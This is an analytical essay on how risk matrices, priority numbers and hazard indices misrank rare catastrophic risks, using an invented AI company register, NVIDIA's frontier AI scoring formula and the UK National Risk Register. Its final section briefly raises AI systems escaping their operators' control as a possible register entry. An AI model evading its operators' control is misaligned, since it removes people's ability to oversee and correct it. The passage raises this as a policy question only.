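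The scale is coarser than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests, because the 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values. No value is a multiple of 11 or 13, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. Many dissimilar failures also share a value. For example, 24 combinations give a risk priority number of 120, including severity 10 with occurrence 2 and severity 2 with occurrence 10, both with detection 6.

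The more serious trouble is that a failure with the worst possible severity can rank below a routine fault. Suppose the company's engineers rated two of the risks in the register like this:

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot gives customers wrong advice | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| E: model materially helps a mass-casualty attack | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |

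A team that acts on anything above 100 would fix the chatbot and leave E alone. A one-point increase in a rating also has a larger proportional effect at the low end of the scale. Raising severity from 1 to 2 doubles the number, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%, even though the highest severity ratings are usually the ones that involve deaths.

Krisper adds that the severity scale mixes four kinds of effect, from annoyance to the failure of a safety function. He also objects that better detection lowers the risk priority number without reducing the hazard. This is only partly fair, because a check that catches a faulty brake before it leaves the factory does prevent the accident. The objection has more force for an AI model already released for download, because the developer may detect misuse later but can't recall the copies.

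In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the result in a table instead of multiplying. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority means the team must either improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. The label indicates how urgently the team should act, not how large the risk is.

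A table avoids the arithmetic problem because its designers had to assign a priority to each combination of ratings. But with severity 10 and detection 8, the priority still drops from high to low when the occurrence rating drops from 2 to 1. E's priority would therefore depend on whether the engineers thought the model's help to an attacker was very unlikely or practically ruled out, which is the judgement they are least able to make.

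### Risk indices

A risk index extends the same idea to any number of factors. Under IEC 31010, a team scores each factor that it believes influences a risk on a scale, then combines the scores with a formula. A simple formula multiplies the factors that raise the risk and divides by those that lower it. Because ordinal scales don't support such formulas, IEC 31010 calls for the team to validate the finished index on a system whose risks are already known. It warns that the results may be meaningless without validation, and that a number can suggest more precision than the method has.

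Validation can give the weights a basis in data, though it doesn't settle whether an organisation should use them. Krisper describes a scheme that Austria's public employment service introduced in 2018 to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. It added up factors such as age, education, disability and gender, using weights that its designers derived from historical data. Women got lower scores than men because the data reflected the job market as it was, and the scheme caused a public dispute. The designers had thousands of past cases to fit, but there are none for harms like E, so nobody can check whether a factor should count double, or whether to add or multiply.

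### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The AI developer whose hazard scores run from 1 to 64 is NVIDIA, the chip maker. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the company's method, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among twelve published policies of this kind. It is a risk index with five factors:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

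Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability), and each of the other factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2. Duration is 2 for a permanent hazard and 0.5 for a transient one. Speed of onset is 2 for a sudden hazard and 0.5 for a gradual one. Detectability is 2 for a latent fault, 1 for a hazard that is hard to detect and 0.5 for one that is easy to detect. Predictability is 2 for a random hazard and 0.5 for a localised one.

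A rare, permanent and hard-to-detect hazard lands near the bottom:

| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rating on every factor | 4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 64 |
| A: frequent wrong advice, intermittent, sudden, hard to detect, random | 4 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 36 |
| Rare, permanent, sudden, latent, random | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
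| Rare, permanent, sudden, hard to detect, random | 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 |
| Rare, permanent, gradual, hard to detect, localised | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 | 3.75 |

The ratings for A are a guess at how NVIDIA's engineers might rate it, but the formula limits any hazard in the lowest frequency class to a score of 16, a quarter of the maximum.

The formula also has no term for the size of the harm. Its severity factor combines how long a hazard lasts with how fast it begins, so one death and 200,000 deaths both count as permanent. The categories (transient, intermittent, permanent, latent) resemble those engineers use for faults in electronic hardware, where they work well. They are harder to apply to the hazards Simkin and colleagues list for frontier models, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.

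NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which the published formula can't produce. The nearest possible values are 48 and 64. Three controls then reduce the score to 5: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and adding a hidden watermark that makes the output easier to detect. The watermark may help people recognise false content, but readers who never check for it will see the same disinformation. The 49 may only be a placeholder, in which case it is little evidence of how NVIDIA's engineers score real products.

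Simkin and colleagues anticipate some of this. They write that the exact quantity of an individual risk gives little insight because stakeholders perceive risk differently, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are more useful. But the formula gets relative levels wrong when it scores A at 36 and E at 16 or less.

Developers also need to state the risk score above which they won't proceed, and they rarely define it well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve developers on how clearly they defined the risk they would accept. All scored below 25%, and many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

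The score isn't NVIDIA's only safeguard. Before the detailed assessment, the company rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three as a preliminary rating. This rating doesn't take likelihood into account. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. The committee would therefore see a model that carried a risk like E, whatever the hazard's score. But engineers who worked through that model's hazards in order of score would still get to the wrong chatbot advice before E.

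## How the cells hide differences and reverse rankings

A company that follows Talbot's advice and drops the scores has no ranks to multiply, but its grid can still misrepresent risks in two ways. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size (range compression), and it can rate the smaller of two risks above the larger (rank reversal).

### Range compression and the open top class

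Some compression is unavoidable because each cell covers a range on both axes. In the example register, the cell for a 5–20% chance of losing $1 million to $10 million includes expected losses from $50,000 to $2 million a year, a 40-fold spread. Every cell bounded on all four sides has a 20- to 50-fold spread.

Cells in the top consequence class have no upper limit, so on JPT's oil-industry grid a $20 million loss can share a cell with the Macondo blowout, which cost roughly $50 billion. If the company cut its estimate for E from $2 trillion to $200 billion, or raised it to $20 trillion, E's cell and colour would stay the same. An open class is convenient for the designer because every loss fits somewhere, but it removes distinctions where the differences are largest.

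Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example from schemes that rank biological agents. They group the share of people who fall ill into classes of 0–1%, 1.1–10%, 10.1–20% and over 20%, so an agent that sickens a quarter of a population falls in the same class as one that sickens nearly everybody. His rule is that two risks should not get the same label if the person rating them believes one is larger. Few matrices in use would pass this test, but it is a reasonable one for the top class, and D and E fail it.

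An open class on the likelihood axis causes similar trouble. Krisper works through an example of Cox's based on MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", although the small leak happens 840 times as often. The small leak is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the ten-pound leak is rated high because its severity is marginal or even critical. Over a week, the medium-rated leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the high-rated one loses 10.

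Reversal can also happen when every class has limits. Rozell takes an example from an earlier paper by Cox and two colleagues, in which analysts rate two biological agents from 1 to 6 on three factors and treat 1–2 as low, 3–4 as medium and 5–6 as high. An agent rated 3, 3 and 6 gets the labels medium, medium, high. An agent rated 4, 4 and 4 gets three mediums and so ranks lower. If the true risk is the product of the three factors, the order is wrong, because the products are 54 and 64. (Rozell prints 36 for the first product, but the correct figure leads to the same conclusion.)

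### Cox's four limitations

Much of the criticism of matrices goes back to Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which lists four limitations:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give identical ratings to very different risks.
- It can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, it can be "worse than useless", because random decisions would be better.
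- Nobody can allocate a safety budget effectively from the categories alone.
- Severity classes can't be objective when the consequences are uncertain, and two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

B and C are both yellow in the register, with the same score. If $500,000 would halve the likelihood of either, spending it on B would reduce expected losses by $750,000 a year, while spending it on C would reduce them by $3 million. The grid doesn't record the cost of a fix or how much risk it removes.

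### Which colourings are consistent

Cox also asked what a matrix must look like for its colours to agree with expected loss. The fullest freely available account of his answer is a 2009 blog post on Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*.

The argument relies on the equal-risk curve, the line joining all pairs of probability and loss that have the same expected loss. The curve for $1 million a year passes through a 100% chance of losing $1 million, a 10% chance of $10 million, a 1% chance of $100 million and a 0.1% chance of $1 billion. It slopes downwards and never touches either axis. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and a grid can't match expected loss perfectly.

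Cox therefore starts with a modest requirement, called weak consistency, that every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. The requirement does not restrict which risks can fall in yellow cells.

Two lemmas follow from this requirement. The first is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers losses of $1 million to $10 million, the red cell to its right covers $10 million to $100 million, and both cover likelihoods of 5–20% a year. A 19% chance of losing $9 million is green, with an expected loss of $1.71 million a year. A 6% chance of losing $11 million is red, with an expected loss of only $660,000. The same thing happens at any shared edge, because the equal-risk curve through the edge's midpoint slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it.

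Under the second lemma, a grid with a green bottom-left cell can't have a red cell in its bottom row or leftmost column. The bottom row runs down to zero likelihood, so every cell in it contains risks with an expected loss close to zero. In the register, a 0.9% chance of losing $90,000 is in the green corner and has an expected loss of $810 a year. A one-in-ten-billion chance of E's $2 trillion loss is at the other end of the same row and has an expected loss of $200 a year. If that cell were red, a red risk would be smaller than a green one. The same problem occurs in the leftmost column, where losses run down to zero. An equal-risk curve close enough to the corner passes through every cell in that row and column.

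A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours. With only red and green, some red cell would have to border a green one.

Cox adds a requirement called betweenness, under which a small rise in likelihood and consequence shouldn't turn a green risk red without passing through an intermediate colour. Formally, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must cross a cell of another colour. A two-by-two grid always fails, because its green and red corners meet in the centre. The common three-by-three grid with three green cells, three red cells and an amber diagonal fails too. If both axes run from 0 to 1 in equal classes, a risk with likelihood 0.66 and consequence 0.33 is green, and one with 0.67 and 0.34 is red. MIL-STD-882C has the same fault, since it rates a "remote" and "marginal" risk low but rates the diagonally adjacent cell, "occasional" and "critical",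 high.

The last requirement is consistent colouring. No grid can always give risks of equal size the same colour, as would be ideal, so Cox asks for this only at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks are as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as the risks in a green cell. A cell is green if its risks are as low as those in other green cells and none is as high as the risks in a red cell. A cell has an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if it contains some risks larger than those in some red cells and others smaller than those in some green cells.

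Cox's theorem states that in a matrix meeting all three requirements, the whole leftmost column and the whole bottom row are green, and no cell in the second column or the second row is red. For three-by-three and four-by-four grids with three colours, that leaves one colouring each. Here is the three-by-three grid:

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
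| 3 | green | yellow | red |
| 2 | green | yellow | yellow |
| 1 | green | green | green |

And the four-by-four:

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 3 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 2 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 1 | green | green | green | green |

With four equal classes on scales from 0 to 1, the largest green risk has a product of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and the smallest red one has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No green risk therefore has a larger product than a red one, but there is no gap between the two ranges.

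Even these grids reliably rank few pairs of hazards. If hazards were spread evenly over the three-by-three grid, about 12% of pairs would have one red and one green, the only pairs that the colours are certain to rank correctly. On the four-by-four grid the share is about 22%.

Thomas and colleagues write that each of the 30 oil and gas papers they examined breaks at least one of the rules for risk matrices. In eight of the papers, a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than those in the red cells. In their example, a 5% chance of a $250 million blowout is yellow and has an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the largest red risk, a 45% chance of losing $25 million, has an expected loss of $11.25 million. The yellow risk is larger only if the blowout would lose more than $225 million. A blowout on the scale of Macondo would have an expected loss of $2.5 billion and would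 still be yellow, because the top consequence class has no upper limit.

A yellow risk can be larger than a red one without violating weak consistency, which uses yellow only to separate red from green. This is a problem because most companies take yellow to mean "medium" and deal with red risks first.

### The cell that holds risk E

Under the theorem, the bottom row of the matrix is green in every column, so even the worst catastrophes get the colour that usually means "acceptable" if they are rare enough.

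In Cox's setting this is less alarming than it sounds, because both scales stop at 1. The worst risk in the bottom-right cell of the three-by-three grid has a product of a third, and every red risk is higher than that. The register's consequence scale has no such maximum. Here is what happens with each colour in the cell for likelihoods under 1% and losses over $100 million, where E sits:

- If the cell is green, it covers risks up to at least $20 billion a year, which is 1% of E's $2 trillion. Weak consistency would then rule out red for any cell that contains a smaller risk. The top-right cell, the worst on the grid, starts at $50 million a year, so no cell could be red.
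- If the cell is red, it contains the $200 risk described above, which is smaller than some green ones.
- If the cell is yellow, it doesn't break weak consistency, but its yellow covers everything from nothing to $20 billion a year and beyond. A manager can't tell from that whether to act.

No single colour fits the cell for the lowest likelihood and highest severity, because its likelihood range runs down to zero and its severity range has no upper limit. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, makes a similar point about chemical plants and other hazardous facilities. It notes that this cell covers the largest part of the risk space, so the events of greatest interest have the most uncertain risks.

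Many official grids avoid green for improbable catastrophes. MIL-STD-882C rates them as medium, and a US Army matrix reproduced in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) colours a catastrophe that will "almost never" happen yellow, its middle rating. Both grids give the same rating to harm that is constant but negligible. The Army's scores are weighted sums, with 0.6 on consequence and 0.4 on likelihood, although Wall describes the formula as a product. The near-impossible catastrophe scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, the same as a "highly likely" event with "marginal" consequences.

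These designers aren't necessarily wrong to break the theorem's axioms. The axioms take expected loss as the measure of risk, and an organisation may care about more than that. Wall argues that risk also depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes, and that colours chosen by anyone else are meaningless. In his earthquake example, the same 20-year cost forecast is a significant risk to a decision maker who regards any cost above 20 as a loss, but an insignificant one if that reference point is above about 27.8.

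Preferences don't have to give extra weight to catastrophes, though. The payoff function in his example raises each loss to the power of 0.7, so a loss ten times as large counts as only about five times as bad. Applied to the full losses in the register, this function still ranks E first by a wide margin, but makes it about 32 times as serious as D, compared with 444 times by expected loss.

Giving a mass-casualty attack more weight doesn't solve the problem either, because any finite weight multiplied by a likelihood close enough to zero is still close to zero. The cell would still mix trivial risks with enormous ones. The company would have to set a minimum likelihood for the lowest class or stop using likelihood for such risks.

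### When the ranking is worse than chance

Cox's most quoted claim is that a matrix can do worse than random choice. His example, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, uses a two-by-two grid. A hazard is rated low if its frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. He assumes that frequency equals a constant minus severity, so more severe hazards are rarer.

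Take 0.75 as the constant and split both axes at 0.5. These are six hazards on that line:

| Severity | Frequency | Colour rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

Every medium hazard on the line has a product below 0.125, and every low hazard has a product of 0.125 or more. The product is largest in the middle of the line, where both values are moderate, but the grid rates hazards there low because both values are below 0.5.

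Suppose the hazards are spread evenly along the line, and someone ranks pairs of them by colour, flipping a coin when the colours match. A third of the hazards are low and two-thirds are medium, so four pairs in nine have different colours, and the person gets all of those wrong. Coin flips get half of the other five right. The person therefore ranks 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who ignores the grid and always flips a coin.

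Negative correlation isn't enough to cause this. If frequency equals 1.25 minus severity, the correlation is just as strong, but the middle of the line falls in the high cell. The products of frequency and severity in that cell are all above 0.375 and those in the medium cells are all below it, so the colours never put a pair in the wrong order. The ranking depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cell borders, which assessors rarely know. Rozell thinks that in homeland security even the correlation between likelihood and consequence is unlikely to be known.

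Negative correlation between likelihood and consequence seems to be common. Rozell notes that the rarest terrorist attacks tend to have the largest impact. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same pattern in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, partly because organisations put the most effort into preventing their worst hazards, which makes those hazards rarer.

The example register is an extreme case of the pattern, since likelihood falls at every step from A to E while the loss rises. Its five risks make ten pairs. Six contain two yellow risks, and the other four contain E and a yellow risk. Ranking by colour gets all four of those wrong. Someone who ranked by colour and flipped a coin for ties would get three of the ten pairs right on average. The register is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens in real registers.

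### A test on blood-borne infections

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the claim with real data on infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions. They chose these infections because Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 gave the frequency of most of them among blood donors. For Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, they had to use the frequency in the whole population, which probably overstates the risk. They placed twelve infections on a grid adapted from UK National Health Service criteria. Each severity class had a value ten times that of the class below, from 10 for very low to 100,000 for very high.

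The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. These are five of the twelve:

| Infection | Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | medium |
| Cytomegalovirus | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | medium |
| TT virus | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | low |
| HIV | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | low |
| Bacterial contamination | 100 | 0.000026 | 0.003 | low |

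Range compression was clear, as products in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a 1,000-fold spread. But there were no reversals, since both medium infections had higher products than all the low ones.

Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate data to look for reversals, because none of the twelve infections had a frequency between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100. They fitted a curve to the real infections and used the edges of its 95% prediction interval to create four hypothetical ones in that gap. The matrix rated two of these medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5. It rated TT virus low, although the virus's product was 10 on the fitted curve and 3 from the actual data. On either figure, the matrix ranked TT virus below two infections with smaller products.

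The study is therefore good evidence of compression and weak evidence of reversal. It shows that a reversal can occur among hazards that resemble real ones, but not how often. The frequencies came from blood tests, but the severities were judgements. The benchmark uses the same severity classes as the grid, so it can't reveal a mistake in them, and this limitation matters for severe harms. If HIV had a severity of more than 3 million instead of 100,000, its product would be higher than that of TT virus, and the ranking of the real infections would look quite different.

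Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations shouldn't abandon matrices entirely, but should use them only to inform decisions. They advise assessors to consider whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated, and to compare the grid with a fitted risk function where data exist. They also describe a drinking-water safety scheme in Alberta, Canada, that sets in advance the numerical scores for both axes and the rule for multiplying them. They think this probably avoids worse-than-random results, provided the numbers are valid.

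### The case for keeping the matrix

Cox wrote that risk matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded ..."; he didn't call for abolishing them. In *Yet another article about risk matrices* (2023), Talbot complains that many people cite Cox's paper as a condemnation without having read it. He accepts Cox's conclusions within the scope of the paper but thinks they apply to badly designed matrices used in isolation, and he answers Cox's four limitations one by one.

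On resolution, he says that a team with more than 20 or 30 risks should combine some of them, and that compression does no harm if the team notices it and looks at the risks again. Combining risks is sensible for a list of 300, but it doesn't help with D and E, which share a consequence class on a list of five. A team also needs the estimates behind the classes to notice the compression, and many registers don't record them.

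On errors, Talbot replies that a negative correlation between frequency and severity is a challenge for every assessment method, and that organisations rarely, if ever, use two-by-two grids. He is right that earthquakes and slips on wet floors need different kinds of management, whatever colour the grid gives them. But the two lemmas hold for grids of any size, and a plain calculation of expected loss handles the correlation and ranks E first. The 0.2% for E may be badly wrong, though that is a separate problem and also affects the grid.

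His account of ordinary risk registers also supports Cox more than he seems to intend. He says most entries cluster in the middle of the grid because risks that are both likely and severe get fixed or put the organisation out of business, and risks that are unlikely and mild aren't worth writing down. If those two corners are empty, the remaining entries will tend to run from frequent and mild to rare and severe, which is the negative correlation in Cox's example.

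Talbot says that under ISO 31000, managers are supposed to allocate resources after a separate evaluation step, not from the matrix. But according to JPT, most companies require mitigation for any risk rated red, so the colour already determines part of the allocation.

To deal with ambiguous inputs, he recommends writing a threat assessment and a precise risk statement before using the matrix. Few critics would disagree, but this means that most of the value comes from work a team could do without a matrix.

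Another objection is to using expected loss as the standard for judging matrices. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, argued that probability and impact are both distributions, so multiplying two single numbers is wrong. The blogger agreed, but replied that the full distribution is often hard to determine, and that Cox's results apply wherever people define risk by a formula such as probability times impact. Alleman's point is a fair criticism of expected loss, but it applies equally to a grid that puts each risk in a single cell.

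A matrix can be made more coherent if its owner stops multiplying likelihood and consequence scores. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which uses rainfall forecasts for Sydney as an example, evaluates forecasts by adding a contribution from each column except the leftmost. It argues that measures of another form, such as certainty times severity, are inconsistent with a coherent use of the matrix, and it identifies this as the essence of Cox's criticism. The framework can be used in any field where the matrix itself is an adequate model of risk. The register's matrix isn't an adequate model, at least in the cell that holds E.

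The defence of risk matrices that best withstands criticism is that they get people talking. Talbot says that they promote discussion, give some consistency, keep a workshop on track and present complex data concisely, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also think that building a matrix can prompt staff to consider what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. Ball and Watt are sometimes cited in defence of matrices too, but Vatanpour and colleagues quote a long critical passage from them, in which they report Cox's conclusion that organisations should not use matrices as substitutes for decisions, as they often do, because allocating resources well depends on much more than likelihood and consequence.

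Nobody in this debate seems to have measured whether a grid leads to better discussion than a plain list of estimates. Rozell would do without the grid and, when time is short, prefers either a very simple calculation with uncategorised numbers or informal expert judgement, which is at least obviously subjective. For a risk such as E, much depends on whether anyone asks why a mass-casualty attack is green. Vatanpour and colleagues want users to be sceptical of the results, but doubt that this will be easy while people regard the matrix as a simple tool.

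## Redrawing the matrix with logarithmic scales

Much of the trouble with the example register's grid arises because its likelihood classes have uneven widths and some of its outer classes have no limit. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes, on which each class is a fixed multiple of the one below. Levine argues that this relieves some of the limitations of linear axes, because the matrix better separates hazards that differ enormously in size, and a new way of grouping the cells makes hazards easier to categorise. Levine demonstrated the method on a hypothetical example, so the case for it rests on arithmetic, not on evidence of better decisions.

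### Why the class numbers can be added

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication behind expected loss into an addition:

log(expected loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

The equal-risk curve, which bends on ordinary axes, is a straight diagonal on logarithmic axes, because a loss ten times as large with a tenth of the probability has the same expected loss. If each class is ten times the one below, such a loss sits one column to the right and one row down. The two class numbers therefore add up to the same total in every cell on a diagonal, and raising that total by 1 means roughly ten times the expected loss.

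This only works if both axes use the same multiple, which the register's original scales did not.

Here is the example register with each class on both axes spanning a factor of ten. Likelihood has six classes, from one in a million a year to certainty, and loss has eight, from $100,000 to $10 trillion.

| Risk | Likelihood class + loss class | Sum | Expected losses with that sum | Actual expected loss a year |
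|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong advice | 6 + 1 | 7 | $10,000 to $1 million | $180,000 |
| B: biased screening | 6 + 2 | 8 | $100,000 to $10 million | $1.5 million |
| C: data leak | 6 + 3 | 9 | $1 million to $100 million | $6 million |
| D: large outage | 5 + 4 | 9 | $1 million to $100 million | $9 million |
| E: mass-casualty attack | 4 + 8 | 12 | $1 billion to $100 billion | $4 billion |

The order now matches expected loss, apart from the tie between C and D. E moves from last to first, and would still rank first alone if the company had overestimated its likelihood a hundredfold. It would tie with C and D only if its true likelihood were below one in 100,000 a year, which is 1/200 of the estimate.

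A reader who thinks 12 is a third worse than 9 will still misunderstand the table, because a difference of three steps is a factor of about a thousand. Printing the dollar range next to each sum helps.

Multiplying the class numbers would still be a mistake, although it happens to rank these five risks correctly and without a tie (6, 12, 18, 20 and 32). A one-in-500,000 annual chance of E's $2 trillion loss has an expected loss of $4 million a year, compared with $25,000 a year for a 0.05% annual chance of losing $50 million. Multiplication ranks the second risk higher, by 9 to 8, whereas addition correctly ranks the first higher, by 9 to 6.

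The company can also colour the cells by their sums. If sums up to 7 are green, 8 and 9 are yellow, and 10 or more are red, every green risk is at most $1 million a year and every red one is at least $10 million. A single yellow diagonal would still keep every red risk above every green one, but green and red cells would touch at their corners, which breaks Cox's betweenness rule. Under Cox's theorem, the whole bottom row had to be green because its likelihoods ran down to zero. Here they stop at one in a million, so the last cell in the row can be yellow.

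### What stays wrong

The UK Ministry of Defence notes that risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell of a grid with tenfold steps, and calls the matrix a coarse tool that can't show whether a system meets a numerical risk requirement. D's cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $100 million to $1 billion. A 9% chance of losing $900 million would get the same rating as D, with nine times the expected loss.

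A risk can also have a larger expected loss than one whose sum is one point higher. A 90% chance of losing $9 million has a sum of 8 and an expected loss of $8.1 million, while a 2% chance of losing $110 million has a sum of 9 and an expected loss of $2.2 million. If risks were spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, about one in 24 pairs with sums one point apart would be in the wrong order. Pairs whose sums differ by two or more are always in the right order. Of the ten pairs in the register, six have sums that differ by two or more, three have sums that differ by one and are in the right order, and C and D tie.

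Narrower classes reduce both problems. If each class were about 3.2 times the one below, the spread within a cell would be tenfold, but the grid would have 192 cells instead of 48 and the assessor would have to tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.4% one. A small change at a boundary could also still move a risk to another class. In a 2015 paper on the design of risk matrices, the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm proposed dropping the classes in many cases and using a diagram of probability against consequence with continuous scales instead. A team can then plot each risk as a point, or as a bar if the estimate is uncertain, and draw the equal-risk lines across the chart.

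Neither design determines where the likelihood scale should stop. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so someone has to choose a floor. The register's floor is one in a million a year, and a $2 trillion loss just below it would still have an expected loss of nearly $2 million a year, more than B. To be sure that nothing it left out had a larger expected loss than A, the company would need a floor of about one in 55 million a year for a $10 trillion loss. Nobody can estimate a likelihood that low from experience. Putting everything rarer into the bottom class would not solve the problem, because that class would again extend down to zero.

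The ceiling is easier to raise. At $10 million a death, $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths, and three more columns would extend the scale to a billion deaths.

The British government has set a floor for its own national risk assessment. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) generally requires evidence that an event has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. At that likelihood, E would have an expected loss of $20 million a year, more than twice D's. Officials can also include an attack without evidence of that probability if they have credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it. An AI company could use a similar rule for misuse risks, since evidence about capability is often easier to get than a yearly probability.

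### The UK National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of that classified assessment. The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. It is a useful example because officials use a matrix for pandemics, nuclear accidents and other catastrophes. The register places 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, on a five-by-five grid, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, describes both scales as logarithmic.

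The likelihood boundaries rise fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%, 5% and 25%. They apply to a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The last two columns convert the classes to yearly chances, assuming that the chance is the same every year:

| Class | Chance in the period | Yearly chance, accidents and hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
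|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |

The top class starts as low as 25% because all the risks are relatively unlikely, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). That edition uses one scale partly so that risks can be compared like for like, but the two periods make this harder. A flood and a cyber attack that each had a 2% chance a year would fall in classes 4 and 3 respectively.

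Impact is scored from minor to catastrophic, based on the most severe effects across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. A "moderate" impact can involve up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If the limits for deaths also rise fivefold, "catastrophic" starts at about 1,000 deaths.

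The guide states no upper limit for the catastrophic class, so the register has the same open top class that hid the difference between D and E. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) identifies a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the two most severe risks, and they share a cell. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. If 1% of those people died, the toll would be about 340,000, or class 8 on an uncapped fivefold scale. The water scenario may also be very bad, and officials raised its impact score to 5 after further analysis, but the grid can't show how the two compare.

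Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. This keeps planning proportionate and gives everyone a definite event to rate, but it also excludes rare, extreme outcomes. The company considered three sizes of leak for C, and discounting the rarest, a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, would remove $5 million of the $11.2 million total expected loss.

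Reviewers have focused on how the method uses scenarios. The Cabinet Office commissioned a review from the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2021, and the Academy's *Building resilience* recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty and understand the broad impacts of a risk. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst case for each risk. Before 2023, the published pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials assumed that a plan for it would largely cover other respiratory diseases. The UK government says it has since adopted several varied scenarios where appropriate. This should help with hazards that can take different forms, though each scenario is still placed in one of 25 cells.

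### Where AI appears in the register

AI isn't on the matrix. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, which erodes the economy, security or way of life over years, rather than an acute risk, which is a distinct event that needs an emergency response. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, and assesses them by a different method. The officials responsible for each acute risk must also show how chronic risks affect it. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and lower the barrier for attackers, according to the government's guide.

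This is reasonable for risks like E. A mass-casualty attack would be an acute event whatever tools the attackers used, and the register already has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Treating AI as a cause that makes these attacks more likely also avoids splitting one outcome into several smaller entries.

It works less well for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, since no existing entry obviously covers that outcome. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, made no commitment, but replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July edition added seven risks. Those the guide describes include a "digital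 resilience failure" and attacks on data infrastructure, but no loss-of-control scenario.

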